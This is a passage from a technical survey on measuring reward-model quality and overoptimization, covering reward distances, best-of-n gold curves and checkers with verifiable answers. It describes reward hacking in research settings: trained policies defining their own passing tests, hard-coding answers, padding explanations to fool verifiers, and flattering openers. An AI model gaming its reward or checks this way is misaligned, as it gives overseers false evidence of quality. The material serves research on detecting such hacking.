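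EPIC also evaluates combinations of states and actions that cannot occur. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward function is inaccurate on such combinations because they lie outside its training data. It proposes DARD, a distance that takes into account which transitions are possible.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, developed a family of distances with stronger guarantees. A STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) distance also removes differences in how a reward is divided among the possible outcomes of an action, as long as the expected reward stays the same. It then rescales both functions to a standard size and measures how far apart they are. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the average total reward of policy $\pi$ under the true reward $R_1$. If the learned reward $R_2$ rates policy $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$, then

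$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U \cdot \big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big) \cdot d(R_1, R_2)$$

for some constant $U$. A matching lower bound guarantees that if the distance is large, switching between some pair of policies causes a correspondingly large loss. Gleave and colleagues had pointed out that no distance can give a lower bound in every environment, because in some environments actions have no effect and no policy is better than another. STARC avoids this by defining the distance for a particular environment.

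Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance of the same form. With a different choice of norms, the correlation for the EPIC version fell to 0.052. In a simulated robot-arm task, a STARC distance ranked four altered reward functions in the expected order, but the estimated distance between the true reward and an equivalent function was about 0.9 instead of 0. The researchers attribute this to sampling noise, which always raises the estimate.

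All three distances require the true reward. Gleave and colleagues suggest that when it is unknown, one could group reward models by their distance from each other and trust the larger groups. This is risky for current language reward models because many share a base model or training data, and so may share errors.

### Ranking policies of known quality

Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, avoid both the true reward and a separate training run for each reward model. Their Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC) starts from pairs of trajectories, or records of an agent's behaviour, in which one is preferred. It involves four steps:

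1. Estimate from the preferred trajectories how valuable each action is to an expert.
2. Train a first policy to imitate the rejected trajectories.
3. Repeatedly make the actions that the expert values more probable, which gives a sequence of policies that should improve at every step.
4. Run each policy from the starting state of every pair, rank the policies by the reward model's scores, and calculate the Spearman correlation with their known order. PPAC is the average over all pairs.

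The guarantee of steady improvement assumes that a single expert policy, optimal under the true reward, produced all the preferred trajectories. The method also assumes that a single weaker policy produced the rejected ones. Preference data for language models usually violates both assumptions, because the responses come from many sources and the preferred one is often the better of two mediocre answers.

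The test used five reward functions whose order of quality was known in advance. These results are for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), measures how well a reward function's ranking of trajectories agrees with a human ranking.

| Reward function | PPAC | TAC | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
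| True reward | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| True reward with potential shaping | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Small bonus for an irrelevant goal | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Large bonus for an irrelevant goal | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Random | −0.93 | −1.00 | 1.89 |

PPAC gave the expected order here and in a grid-world task. The estimated STARC distance from the true reward was larger for the shaped reward, which is equivalent to the true one, than for the reward with a small irrelevant bonus. TAC could not separate the first four reward functions, but every pair compared an expert with a half-trained policy, and almost any sensible reward function ranks such a pair correctly. TAC can also use longer rankings, which might have separated the four.

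Wang, Ou and colleagues did not test language models. They also note that a high PPAC is evidence for a reward model only within the range of behaviour that the trajectories cover. Every policy in the sequence lies on a path from the rejected behaviour to the expert's, but a policy optimized for high proxy reward may leave that path. A reward model with a PPAC of 1 could therefore still have a serious flaw off the path that such a policy could exploit.

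### Which numbers to report together

A few points from the curve preserve most of what the single scores lose. For each reward model, a useful minimum is:

- the gold gain at the optimization pressure planned for actual use;
- the highest gold gain and the pressure at which it occurred, or a note that gold reward was still rising;
- the gold gain at the highest pressure tested;
- the gain from optimizing the gold signal itself at the same pressures.

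The exploitable proxy in the example, whose planned use is best-of-6, gives gold gains of 0.70 at best-of-6, 0.83 at best-of-43 and 0.67 at best-of-860. Selection by the gold model gives 0.90, 1.39 and 1.82 at the same sample sizes. Readers can see from these figures that the proxy is adequate for light selection but poor for heavy selection, and can calculate the fall from the peak and the normalised drop ratio. The report should also name the optimizer and the unit of pressure, and give the variation between random seeds.

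The last item on the list is often unavailable in open-ended tasks. If the gold signal is human judgement, finding the best of 860 responses would require people to judge all 860 for every prompt. Both $\gamma$ and the normalised drop ratio require that figure, but the first three items need human judgements only of the responses that the proxy selects.

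## Best-of-n sampling as a cheap test before reinforcement learning

A developer can get nearly all of these figures without training a policy, by sampling one large pool of responses to each prompt and calculating which ones best-of-$n$ would pick. It is less certain how well the results predict the outcome of reinforcement learning with the same reward model.

### From one pool to a whole curve

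The test has four steps:

1. Choose prompts like those planned for training, and have the starting policy write $N$ responses to each. $N$ must be at least as large as the largest $n$ of interest.
2. Score every response with the proxy reward model and with the gold signal.
3. For each prompt, sort the responses by proxy score, from $y_1$ (lowest) to $y_N$ (highest).
4. Calculate the expected gold score of the best-of-$n$ choice for each $n$, and average over the prompts.

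One could do the last step by drawing $n$ responses at random many times and noting the gold score of the winner. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes an early OpenAI system that answered questions with the help of a web browser, gives a more efficient method. It averages over every possible group of $n$ responses from the pool:

$$\hat{g}_n = \sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, g(y_i),$$

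where $g(y_i)$ is the gold score of response $y_i$. The fraction is the share of groups in which $y_i$ has the highest proxy score, since the other $n-1$ members must come from the $i-1$ responses ranked below it. The estimate is unbiased for every $n$ up to $N$, so one pool gives the whole curve.

In the earlier example, the five responses A to E have gold scores from 5 down to 1, and the reward model ranks them E, A, B, C, D. The responses form ten groups of three. The reward model ranks E first in six groups, A in three and B in one, so the estimated gold score for best-of-3 is $0.6 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 4 = 2.5$.

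The binomial coefficients become enormous for large pools, but the weights can be computed without them. The top response has weight $n/N$, and multiplying the weight of $y_i$ by $(i-n)/(i-1)$ gives the weight of $y_{i-1}$.

The estimate becomes noisier as $n$ approaches $N$ because it depends on fewer responses. With a pool of 1,024 responses per prompt, the best-of-64 estimate effectively averages about 30 of them, while the best-of-1,024 estimate uses only one. An apparent drop in the curve at large $n$ is therefore convincing only with many prompts or a larger pool.

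### The same pressure for every reward model

The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ follows from a short calculation. Let $u$ be the share of the starting policy's responses that score below a given response. Selecting the best of $n$ multiplies the probability density at $u$ by $n u^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected responses. For these responses, $\log u$ averages $-1/n$, so

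$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This gives 1.84 nats for $n = 16$, 3.17 for $n = 64$ and 5.93 for $n = 1{,}024$.

The formula assumes that the policy never writes the same response twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that without this assumption it is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, the policy answers 0 or 1 with equal probability and the reward model prefers 1. As $n$ grows, the selected answer is almost always 1 and the true divergence approaches $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) proves the same bound differently.

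Beirami and colleagues also prove that the formula is too high by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the policy's most likely response. This bound guarantees an error below 0.1 nats at $n = 1{,}024$ only if no response is more likely than about 1 in 21 million. Long explanations usually meet this condition, but one-word answers do not, so for short answers it is safer to plot gold reward against $n$ itself.

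The formula holds for any reward model that gives no ties, so at a given $n$ all such reward models apply the same optimization pressure. PPO, by contrast, can move the policy much further against one reward model than against another in the same number of steps. Best-of-$n$ also has no learning rate or KL penalty to tune, and it always finds the highest-scoring response in the pool, so the optimizer cannot be the cause if the selected responses are poor and the pool contained better ones.

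Best-of-n sampling takes less work mostly because the responses and their gold scores can be reused. With 500 prompts and 1,024 responses to each, the policy generates 512,000 responses and the gold signal scores them once. Each additional reward model must score all 512,000, but no new responses are needed. That is still a lot of scoring, as with $\gamma$, but a pool of 64 responses per prompt needs only 32,000 scores and is enough for a developer who plans light selection.

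The gold signal in *WebGPT* was a second reward model, trained on a separate part of the data. Its scores predicted human preferences well up to best-of-64. According to the paper, these scores would likely become too optimistic for sufficiently large $n$, because selection would exploit errors that the two reward models share.

### Recent cases of falling gold reward

Experiments that checked the answers show how large the fall can be. *From Curiosity to Caution* had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write up to 512 responses to each problem and chose among them with an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The table compares this reward model with a selector that ignored its scores and picked the response most typical of the policy's usual answers to school mathematics problems.

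| Test | Reward model, peak accuracy | Reward model, best-of-512 | Most typical response, best-of-512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 22.1% |

On all three tests, the simple selector did better at 512 responses than the reward model did at its peak. So the pools still contained plenty of correct answers, but the reward model ranked wrong ones above them. Two small Skywork reward models showed the same rise and fall on GSM8K. Part of the fall may be due to formatting, because the prompts required the final answer in a set form and at least one top-ranked response did not use it.

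The same thing can happen in robot control. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a robot policy proposed up to 75 short action sequences at each decision, and a physics simulator predicted each result and scored it for safety and progress. The researchers added errors to this simulator, such as about 10 cm of noise in the predicted object positions, and rescored the chosen action with an accurate simulator.

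In a task of placing a frying pan, raising $n$ from 5 to 75 increased the predicted reward from 0.119 to 0.196, while the accurate reward fell from 0.004 to −0.001. When the simulator exaggerated the robot's movements, safe completion in the hardest tasks involving interaction with people fell from 82% at $n = 30$ to 70% at $n = 75$. Khattar and colleagues picked these cases because they show the effect clearly. The second comparison has only 50 episodes at each $n$.

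Over all 60 cases and three kinds of error, selection with the faulty simulator still helped. Going from 1 to 75 candidates raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0% and reduced the share of episodes with a safety violation from 10.3% to 9.1%. With the accurate simulator, the figures were 49.8% and 4.5%. The faulty simulator thus achieved about half of the accurate simulator's gain in safe completion but only a fifth of its reduction in violations. If the gold signal has several parts, they are worth plotting separately.

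Khattar and colleagues also reused saved candidates to show how the errors arise. They considered only actions that the noisy simulator predicted to be safe, and counted how often the highest-scoring one was actually unsafe. The count rose from 95 decisions with 5 candidates to 161 with 75 candidates. More candidates gave the selector more chances to find an unsafe action that the simulator had wrongly predicted to be safe.

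*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "hacking threshold" for the selection strength beyond which true reward falls, and treats it as the ideal setting for deployment. A developer who plans to deploy best-of-$n$ can read this setting directly from the gold curve, but the curve is only indirect evidence for one who plans to use reinforcement learning.

### What carries over to reinforcement learning

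Best-of-$n$ sampling and reinforcement learning both favour responses with high proxy reward. If gold reward falls as $n$ grows, the starting policy already produces responses that the proxy overrates, so training can find and reinforce them. Beirami and colleagues cite a later proof that best-of-$n$ asymptotically achieves the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence, which is also the goal of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the curves for the two methods looked similar.

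But Malik and colleagues showed in PPO runs, and Razin and colleagues proved, that a reward model that is good for one method can be poor for the other.

Best-of-$n$ also applies limited optimization pressure. OpenAI's 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that reinforcement learning typically reached a KL divergence of around 10 nats before the true objective began to decline. Best-of-$n$ would need an $n$ of around 60,000 to reach the same divergence.

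The most serious limitation is that best-of-$n$ can select only what the starting policy writes. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 responses has a flaw that the reward model scores above everything else. A pool of 1,024 responses contains at least one of them with probability

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-5})^{1024} \approx 1\%.$$

In a test with 500 prompts, best-of-1,024 sampling would select the flawed response on about five of them, which would hardly change the average gold score. Sampling would need about 69,000 responses per prompt to select the flawed response half the time.

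Reinforcement learning can learn to exploit the flaw with far fewer samples. A run of 300 steps with 256 responses each draws 76,800 responses. Even if the policy never changed, the flaw would have a 54% chance of appearing at least once. When it does appear, its high reward makes similar responses more likely in later batches, where they can be rewarded again. A policy that wrote only such responses would have moved about 11.5 nats from its starting point, far less than the policies moved in some of the PPO runs by Coste and colleagues.

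However, training does not always amplify a rare flaw. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studied policies trained on the verdicts of language model judges, with 76,800 responses per run. In one run, the policy was not seeded with the exploit and produced only five responses of the relevant kind. All five were rewarded, but exploitation never started by the paper's criterion, which requires the share of wrong but accepted responses of that kind to rise at least 5 percentage points above its initial level in two consecutive evaluations. A longer run might have ended differently.

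### Forecasting when exploitation takes over

Since the outcome depends on how training unfolds, another option is to simulate training. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) does this for programming tasks with known loopholes. In its main environment, a policy could define its own test function and receive full reward when that function passed, even if the program failed the real tests. The paper defines the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the responses exploit the loophole.

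SimHack gives each prompt three probabilities: that the policy's response is correct, that it exploits the loophole, and that it does neither. It then draws a batch of simulated outcomes and updates the probabilities for all prompts, including those outside the batch. It estimates the size of these updates from a few real training runs (reference runs). Repeating these two steps produces one simulated run, and many simulated runs produce a distribution of onset times. The initial probabilities come from 1,024 real responses to each prompt, the same kind of pool a best-of-1,024 test needs.

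For the main test, the team fitted SimHack to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter policy. They then predicted the onset for a 4-billion-parameter policy under eight new training recipes, which differed in prompt order, learning rate or the number of responses per prompt. They trained the larger policy ten times with each recipe to check the predictions. For comparison, they used five of the ten real runs to predict the other five.

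| | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Loss for the 20th percentile of onset (lower is better) | 7.9% | 8.3% |

SimHack's error ranged from 0% to 19.3%. The recipe with zero error had a low learning rate, and predictions from the five real runs also had zero error on it. Probably none of its runs reached onset, in which case the paper records the last training step instead. Without this recipe, the average error is 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the five real runs.

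Training also varies by chance. The median onset in one set of five real runs differed by about a quarter, on average, from the median in another set of five with the same recipe. A single training run per reward model is therefore a noisy target for checking a best-of-n test.

SimHack takes less computing time than training with every recipe. The ten reference runs took about 133 hours on A100 GPUs, and one run of the larger policy took about 49. Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose four prompt orders. In real training, these orders delayed onset by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orders.

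The experiments also show why a test on the starting policy has limited predictive power. A policy that exploited the loophole more often before training sometimes took much longer to reach onset. Drawing more responses per prompt or putting the easiest prompts first could bring onset forward. In a second environment, a program earned full reward by passing the examples printed in the prompt. Among the initial programs that passed only those examples, real but incorrect attempts at a solution were fairly common, and programs with hard-coded answers were much rarer. A best-of-$n$ test would mostly have found the incorrect attempts, but the hard-coded programs came to dominate during training.

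SimHack can estimate when a known exploit will take over, but it cannot discover exploits that the experimenters don't already know how to detect. In the experiments so far, the reward came from program tests with a deliberate loophole rather than from a learned reward model with graded scores, and the new recipes used the same prompts as the reference runs.

### Interpreting a pass or a fail

A reward model fails the test if gold reward starts to fall before the planned $n$, or if selecting with the proxy raises gold reward much less than selecting with the gold signal. Failure is sufficient reason not to use the model for best-of-$n$ at that $n$. For reinforcement learning, it is a warning that the policy could easily find responses the reward model overrates. It does not prove that the trained policy will be bad, because training may stop early, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments reinforcement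 learning reached a higher peak gold reward than best-of-$n$.

Reading the selected responses helps researchers judge how serious a failure is. If the responses share a feature, such as great length or a missing final answer, a policy can probably learn that feature and apply it to every prompt. Unrelated mistakes on different prompts are harder for a policy to generalize.

A reward model passes if gold reward keeps rising as $n$ increases, or levels off close to the result of selecting by the gold signal. Passing justifies using the model for best-of-$n$ sampling up to the tested $n$, with the same policy and similar prompts, to the extent that the gold signal can be trusted. For reinforcement learning, passing rules out only flaws common enough to affect the average gold reward.

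The same pool can rule out somewhat rarer flaws if the developer also checks the top-scoring response to each prompt. A flaw that occurs in 1 in 100,000 responses appears about five times among 512,000, and if the reward model scores it above everything else, the flawed response ranks first for its prompt each time. If no such flaw turns up, its frequency is below about 1 in 170,000 with 95% confidence, assuming it is equally likely on every prompt.

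Even this limit applies only to the starting policy. Repeating the test with a checkpoint from partway through training covers responses the policy has since learned to write. Passing the test is therefore a good reason to begin a training run, but the run still needs regular gold checks.

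## Tasks with checkable answers as an exact gold signal

In mathematics, programming and some synthetic tasks, a short program can check whether a response is correct. A developer can then optimize a policy against a learned reward model and use the program to grade the same responses. The developer uses these grades only for the gold curve, not to train the reward model or reward the policy. If the grades affected training, the policy could learn to exploit the program's mistakes, and the program would become another proxy.

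A sum has one right answer, so a program can grade responses to it without the disagreement that can arise when people compare two essays. The program also has no learned preference for length or confident phrasing, whereas a judge panel may share such preferences with the proxy. Comparing answers takes little enough compute to grade every response at every checkpoint. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) uses accuracy on mathematics as the gold signal to test policies trained against process reward models, and one version of $\gamma$ also relies on checked answers.

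### Errors in the checkers

A checker that compares only final answers accepts a solution whose mistakes cancel out, and it can reject a correct one. *AceMath* (2024), which describes a family of mathematics models, notes that an answer may appear as ½, 1/2 or 0.5, and that matching tools inevitably mark some correct answers wrong. To clean its training labels, *AceMath* scored the solutions with another reward model and used only the lowest-scoring of those marked wrong. This filtering is reasonable for training data, but in a gold signal it would reintroduce a reward model's biases.

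Programming has a similar problem, because a program can pass all the available tests and still fail on other inputs. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit by Rajan of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair problems. The audit found that an incorrect patch passed the tests in 28.5% of the tasks.

Whether such errors distort a gold curve depends on whether they change during optimization. Suppose the checker accepts a share $a$ of wrong responses and rejects a share $b$ of right ones. If the true share of right responses is $c$, the measured share is

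$$(1-b)\,c + a\,(1-c).$$

If $a$ and $b$ are constant, the measurement multiplies any change in $c$ by $1-a-b$. For example, if the tests pass 10% of wrong programs and fail 5% of right ones, a true fall from 60% to 50% is measured as a fall from 61% to 52.5%. The curve is flatter but peaks in the same place, and the normalised drop ratio does not change.

But if the policy moves towards wrong programs that the tests happen to pass, $a$ rises. If $a$ goes from 10% to 30% during the same fall, the measured share rises from 61% to 62.5%. Hiding the checker makes this less likely, because training then doesn't directly reward programs that the checker wrongly passes. It can still happen if the reward model overrates the same programs.

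### RewardMATH

In *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) used checked answers to test a benchmark. They were responding to faults in the mathematics part of RewardBench, which pairs correct human-written solutions with incorrect ones from GPT-4. People often skip steps, so a reward model can tell the two apart by style without following the mathematics.

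RewardMATH takes its problems from MATH500. Each problem has one correct solution, which GPT-4 rewrote from a human-written one, and nine incorrect solutions from various language models. The reward model gets a problem right only if it scores the correct solution above all nine others, so random guessing would get 10% of problems right.

The team then optimized policies with best-of-$n$ and PPO and measured the share of correct answers. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* reports that these results correlated strongly with RewardMATH scores and little or not at all with RewardBench scores. Reward models with higher RewardMATH scores also showed less decline under strong best-of-$n$ selection. The small model Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b ranked near the top of RewardBench but overoptimized quickly, and it scored 7% on RewardMATH, which is worse than guessing.

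*AceMath* collected 64 solutions to each problem in seven test sets, drew eight at random, had each reward model choose one, and checked the chosen solution's answer. It averaged the results over 100 draws.

| Reward model | RewardBench mathematics | RewardMATH | Best-of-8, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.7% | 20.5% | not tested |
| InternLM2-20B | 95.1% | 34.0% | 61.3% |
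| InternLM2-7B | 94.9% | 37.3% | 62.5% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B | 78.5% | 51.3% | 66.2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 92.6% | 57.8% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 96.0% | 68.5% | 68.5% |
| AceMath-72B-RM | 97.1% | 68.9% | 69.5% |

RewardMATH ranks the six tested models in the same order as best-of-8 does. For RewardBench, the Spearman correlation with the best-of-8 result is 0.49, calculated from the table. Six models is a small sample, and best-of-8 applies little selection pressure, but the result supports the original claim. Choosing answers with either of the two InternLM2 models did worse than taking the most common answer among the eight, which was right 65.0% of the time.

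The pairs in RewardMATH must be harder than those in RewardBench, because the larger number of comparisons can't fully explain the low scores. ArmoRM misranks 1.3% of the RewardBench pairs. If it misranked RewardMATH pairs equally often, it would make a mistake in the nine comparisons on at most 12% of problems and score at least 88%, but it scores 20.5%.

A high score also partly reflects the ability to solve the problems. *Confidence as a Reward* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) used ordinary language models as reward models, scoring each solution by the average probability that the model gave to the tokens of the final answer. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct reached 40.2% this way without being trained as a reward model. Across eight language models, the correlation between this score and mathematical ability was 0.83. RewardMATH does not test how well such confidence scores would hold up if a policy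 were trained on them.

### Checking the reasons as well as the answer

Arunkumar and colleagues built a task in which a program can also check the reasons for an answer. The task uses gates, which are lists of rules that allow or block an AI agent's request to use a tool. Each request has ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the target domain, which gives 124,416 possible requests. The language model receives a request, the rules and the decision, and writes two to four sentences explaining the decision.

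Since the program can try every possible request, it can work out exactly which features mattered. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them fixes the decision, whatever the values of the other features. A minimal sufficient reason is a sufficient set that would no longer be sufficient without any one of its features. The program extracts the features that an explanation cites and calculates two quantities:

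- precision $P$, the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient reason;
- recall $R$, the largest share of any single minimal sufficient reason that the explanation covers.

The exact score is $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall, minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. One explanation from late in a training run cited eight features, including all three that mattered. Its precision was 0.375 and its recall was 1, so its exact score was 0.55.

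The team then made seven kinds of faulty verifier, each with one defect common in practice. Before training anything, they audited every verifier except the language model judge on purpose-written texts. Some texts cited exactly the right features. Others cited half of the right features, all ten features, only irrelevant features or no features, or gave the wrong decision. Selection error is the share of text pairs in which the verifier gives the worse text the higher score, with ties counting as half an error. The signed gap is the verifier's average score minus the average exact score, so a positive gap means the verifier's scores are too high on average.

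In the main experiment, the team trained Qwen3-4B for 150 steps against each verifier while the exact program scored every response in the background. Before training, the model's exact score was 0.731 on 96 requests under gates held out from training. Training on the exact score raised this to 0.838 with one random seed and 0.905 with another. The last column of the table gives the exact score after training, with two values where the team ran two seeds. The selection errors and signed gaps come from a second audit, which used the same kind of gates as the training and included the judge. The team ran this audit after the main experiment but before repeating that experiment with other software.

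| Verifier | Defect | Selection error | Signed gap | Exact score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | No penalty for irrelevant features | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | No penalty for irrelevant features | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Checks the decision, not the reasons | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Noise, 5% | Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
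| Noise, 15% | The same, 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% | The same, 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses related features | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated rules | One rule missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model judge | A model extracts the cited features | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

### What the audit predicted

With the sufficiency and recall-only verifiers, the policy learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. In one sufficiency run, the verifier's score on the test requests reached 0.940 while the exact score fell to 0.667. The explanations did not get longer in words, so a length check would have missed the padding.

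Training mostly stopped with the outcome-only verifier because nearly every response stated the right decision. In 137 of the 150 steps, all eight sampled responses had the same score, which gave the policy no learning signal. This is the extreme case of the low reward variance that Razin and colleagues analysed. In the audit, this verifier also ranked the texts barely better than chance, which shows that checking the final answer measures little about reasoning.

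Noise weakened the training signal without producing any particular exploit. Coarse categories, outdated rules and the language model judge did little or no harm, because they rarely changed which of two texts scored higher.

According to Arunkumar and colleagues, the audit, combined with a short pilot that measures how often all the scores are equal, predicts which of these outcomes will occur. Low selection error predicts little harm, while high selection error predicts padding if the verifier is too generous and a weakened signal if it is too strict. The judge fits this rule, but only in hindsight. At the start of training, its scores averaged 0.884, against an exact 0.731, and the team informally expected the policy to exploit it. Instead, the run ended level with the exact-score runs, and the second audit, done afterward, found few ranking errors and a negative gap.

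The team also estimated that generous verifiers do 2.3 times as much damage as strict ones per unit of selection error and per step that changes the policy. Damage is the exact score lost compared with training on the exact score. Total damage in the main experiment shows no such difference. The 15% noise, sufficiency and recall-only verifiers have selection errors of about 0.2, and each did between 0.18 and 0.23 points of damage. A second implementation did show a difference, with damage of 0.01 to 0.02 for 15% noise, 0.08 to 0.09 for sufficiency and 0.12 for recall only.

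That second implementation repeated the experiment with different software, two base models and several training settings. Training on the sufficiency verifier did damage in all ten comparisons, and the damage exceeded two standard errors in seven. But the damage ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the main experiment, and none of the explanations the team tested accounted for the gap. In one setting, a formula fitted to the main experiment had predicted damage of 0.389 for the outcome-only verifier, but the actual damage was 0.033. The audit can therefore help people choose between verifiers, but it can't be used to estimate how much quality a training run will lose.

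Selection error is 1 minus pairwise accuracy, measured on a purpose-built test set. Accuracy was informative here because the test set contained the behaviour the policy later learned. The team could include padded texts because they had designed the verifiers and knew what each one did not check. For a learned reward model, developers would have to guess which flaws to put in the test. The study trained no model larger than 4 billion parameters, and all but one of its verifiers were hand-written programs.

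### When acceptance rises and correctness falls

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a checker as the training reward, so the checker is the proxy and actual correctness is the gold signal. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses what happens if the checker accepts every correct response but also some incorrect ones.

Let $p$ be the share of responses that the checker accepts and $q$ the share of accepted responses that are incorrect. The share of all responses that are correct is then $p(1-q)$. Over training time $t$, it changes at the rate

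$$\frac{d}{dt}\big[p(1-q)\big] = (1-q)\frac{dp}{dt} - p\,\frac{dq}{dt}.$$

The first term is the gain from higher acceptance, and the second is the loss from a worse mix of accepted responses. Moya and colleagues call it reward hacking when reward rises while correctness falls, which happens if the loss exceeds the gain. A growing share of incorrect responses among those accepted is not sufficient for reward hacking, because correctness can still improve if acceptance rises fast enough.

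An invented training run shows the difference:

| Checkpoint | Accepted | Incorrect share of accepted | Accepted but incorrect | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| Middle | 70% | 30% | 21% | 49% |
| End | 80% | 45% | 36% | 44% |

From the first checkpoint to the middle one, the share of accepted answers that are incorrect grows, but correctness also rises, from 40% to 49%. From the middle checkpoint to the last, acceptance rises by 10 points while correctness falls to 44%, which is reward hacking. At 80% acceptance, correctness would have stayed at 49% if the incorrect share had stopped at about 39%. A developer who compared only the first and last checkpoints would see a 4-point rise in correctness and miss the decline.

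Whether the incorrect share of accepted responses grows depends partly on its current size. With only one correct, one accepted but incorrect and one rejected response, the share grows only if the accepted incorrect response is already more likely than the correct one. In a language model, an update that favours one response also changes the probability of others, so the share can grow from a low starting point if the update that makes correct responses more likely raises the probability of accepted errors even more. In a small simulation, both acceptance and correctness rose when 10% of accepted responses were incorrect at the start. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

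Moya and colleagues also prove that a developer cannot always detect the problem from the training record alone. The same checker might accept only correct responses in one case and some incorrect ones in another. The policy would get the same rewards and make the same updates in both cases, so the records would be identical. Knowledge of the task may help the developer tell the cases apart, but otherwise they need separate information about correctness, such as results from a stricter hidden checker.

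In their language model experiment, Qwen2-0.5B had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint in which those two digits were right and the earlier ones were wrong. After training, the checker accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. To make the flaw easy to find, the team had included the hint and fine-tuned the model on a mixture in which 30% of the examples were wrong answers that the checker accepted. The experiment therefore shows that the gap between accepted and correct responses can be large, but it doesn't measure how often such gaps occur.

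If a checker also rejects some correct responses, acceptance and correctness can diverge for another reason. A policy may stop writing correct answers in a format the checker rejects, which lowers correctness without increasing accepted errors.

### Whether the results apply to open-ended writing

The main objection to using these tasks is that flaws found in mathematics may have little to do with the flaws that matter in an essay or a conversation. Kim and colleagues tested their benchmark design only on mathematics and say that extending it to other tasks is a crucial next step.

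Some evidence suggests that the results carry over. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* compared benchmark scores with human votes on policies trained using different reward models. Mathematics scores predicted the votes better than scores on any other single subject with checkable answers, which suggests that reward models that are good at mathematics tend to be good in general. The result is weaker evidence about whether a policy would exploit the same flaws in mathematics and in other subjects, because the policies were trained with direct preference optimization, which learns from fixed pairs of responses and does not search for new high-scoring ones.

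Wen and colleagues' best-of-$n$ results are less encouraging because accuracy on other types of prompt predicted the mathematics outcome poorly. A reward model's performance in mathematics therefore seems partly independent of its performance elsewhere.

A learned exploit can persist on new material. Arunkumar and colleagues tested the model trained against the sufficiency verifier on requests under five real access policies, with features it had never encountered. It still cited nearly everything, with a recall of 0.965 and a precision of 0.702. Its overall score of 0.779 was the highest of the six models tested, although the differences were within the margin of error. The score had penalized padding in the original task but favoured it here, so even an exact gold signal can hide an exploit when its parts are combined into one number. The new task was still to explain access decisions,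 so the result does not show transfer to a new kind of writing.

Padding in open-ended tasks can have a similar cause. The recall-only verifier rewarded relevant features but did not penalize irrelevant ones. The medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues used also favored inclusion, and responses also accumulated extra material. A checkable task can therefore show what a policy does when its reward has no penalty for excess.

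Reward model flaws that affect only tone are harder to find with checkable answers. If a reward model overrates flattery, a policy trained with it on mathematics may learn to open every solution with a compliment. Its answers would still be correct, so the gold curve would not reveal the flaw.

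## Metrics that compare many responses or weight errors

Scoring a fixed test set takes far less computation than producing a gold curve, so several teams have tried to make these tests more informative. Some have the reward model score more than two responses to each prompt. Others give some ranking errors more weight, or ignore errors that should do no harm in training.

### Five metrics on one list

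Suppose a prompt has four responses with known gold scores, and three invented reward models score them.

| Response | Gold score | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
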